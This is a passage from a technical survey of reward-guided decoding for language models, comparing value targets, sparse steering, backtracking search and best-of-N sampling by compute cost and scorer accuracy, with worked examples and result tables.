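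Rashid and colleagues also argue that the reward of the best completion is a better target than the mean reward. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding gives the first opening a value of 0, its mean reward, and so ranks it below the second, although only the first can lead to the best response. They conclude that values shouldn't depend on the base model, since guidance is meant to improve that model.

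That conclusion holds only when guidance is strong enough to reach the good ending. At β = 1, the exact decoding rule gives the risky opening a value of about 202 and the safe one about 55, so it favours the risky opening. At β = 4, the values are 2.35 and 2.72, so it favours the safe one. FaRMA's target ranks the risky opening higher in both cases.

Taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary may also introduce errors. If 32,000 scores had independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the largest error would be about four standard deviations. The maximum would tend to pick a token whose score is too high, and the loss would then push the prefix's score too high as well. Real errors are not independent, but most tokens never follow that prefix in the training responses, so their scores may be unreliable.

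### Steering fewer tokens and searching more

Sparse Junction Steering saves computation by guiding only the tokens about which the base model is uncertain. If it considers ten candidates, and the scorer is as large as the base model and stores its results for the prefix, guiding every token takes 11 forward passes per token. Guiding 20% of tokens takes an average of about 3.8: one for the base model, two for the candidates, and 0.8 for passing the unguided tokens through the scorer. Best-of-8 takes 16 by the same count, in line with the earlier finding that Sparse Junction Steering matched it with roughly a quarter of the computation.

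Hu and colleagues combined value-guided search with best-of-N and timed it on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Sampling took substantially less time than ordinary best-of-N of the same quality. However, the value model has to stay in memory throughout, so one as large as the base model doubles the memory needed for weights, even if the search steers only a few tokens.

Chen and colleagues report that tree search with language models as scorers was at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking and iterative correction, with negligible gains in accuracy. Some of the extra time was spent completing partial programs so that they could be scored.

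The guaranteed number of steps for VGB, the method that backtracks, grows as H²κ⁴, where H is the response length and κ is the multiplicative error. Going from 128 to 1,024 tokens at the same κ therefore multiplies it by 64. The steps in a single walk run one after another, so adding hardware doesn't make the walk finish sooner.

In the same formula, reducing κ from 2 to 1.1 cuts the guaranteed number of steps by a factor of 11, so a scorer with the lower κ could be worth using even if each run took several times as long. The formula gives an upper bound, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

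### A better scorer or more samples

A developer with a fixed amount of computation per response can spend it on a larger scorer or on more samples. Suppose the base model has seven billion parameters. A scorer with 0.3 billion orders 70% of response pairs correctly, and a scorer with seven billion does better. Generating and scoring one sample takes computation in proportion to 7.3 with the small scorer and 14 with the large one, so the small scorer allows nearly twice as many samples. If true rewards and scores jointly follow a normal distribution, one can calculate how accurate the large scorer must be to make best-of-N equally good:

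| Samples with the large scorer | Samples with the small scorer | Pairwise accuracy the large scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 77.0% |
| 10 | 19 | 74.9% |
| 50 | 95 | 72.5% |

With a small budget, the large scorer is worth using only if it is clearly more accurate. As the budget grows, doubling the number of samples helps less and less, so a smaller gain in accuracy is enough. The normal distribution also leaves out the rare, badly overrated responses that harm large searches, so there is more reason to use the large scorer if it makes fewer such mistakes.

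The best-of-N guarantee of Huang and colleagues points the same way, since beyond the best N it improves only if the scorer does.

None of these studies varies how a fixed compute budget is divided, but some compare scorers of different sizes. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test with Mistral 7B, best-of-8,192 lost 12% in accuracy with OASST and gained 64% with ArmoRM. Judging by parameter count (1.4 billion for OASST and about eight billion for ArmoRM), generating and scoring each sample takes less than twice as much compute with ArmoRM. Drawing more samples with OASST could not have closed the gap, because accuracy was already falling.

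Li and colleagues also guided LLaMA-7B with a three-billion-parameter reward model. The next table compares this reward model with their usual seven-billion-parameter one on HH-RLHF. Without guidance, LLaMA-7B had a GPT-4 score of 5.26.

| | 7B scorer, minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 score | 3B scorer, minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 239 | 5.82 | 134 | 3.49 |
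| CARDS | 76 | 6.28 | 47 | 5.48 |

The smaller reward model cut the time by about 40%, but it made ARGS worse than no guidance and removed most of the benefit of CARDS. Much of the time CARDS saved came from rejecting fewer segments, which reduced the number of base model runs from 833 to 541. Size may not be the only reason quality fell. The two reward models were trained differently, and Li and colleagues found that ARGS does worse when its reward model tokenizes text differently from the base model.

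A scorer can still be small relative to a large base model. GenARM's seven-billion-parameter reward model adds about 10% to a 70-billion-parameter base model's computation per token, whereas best-of-16 needs at least 16 times the base model's computation. Which method gave better answers depended on the correction for response length.

Training compute matters less the more a system is used. The two-hour PARGS training run took eight GPU-hours, about as much as generating 200 best-of-20 responses in Li and colleagues' timings, though on different GPUs. If a scorer that took this much compute to train made best-of-10 as good as best-of-20 had been, the GPU time saved would match the GPU time spent on training after about 400 responses. A seven-billion-parameter scorer would take longer to train and to run, so it would need more responses to make up for its training.
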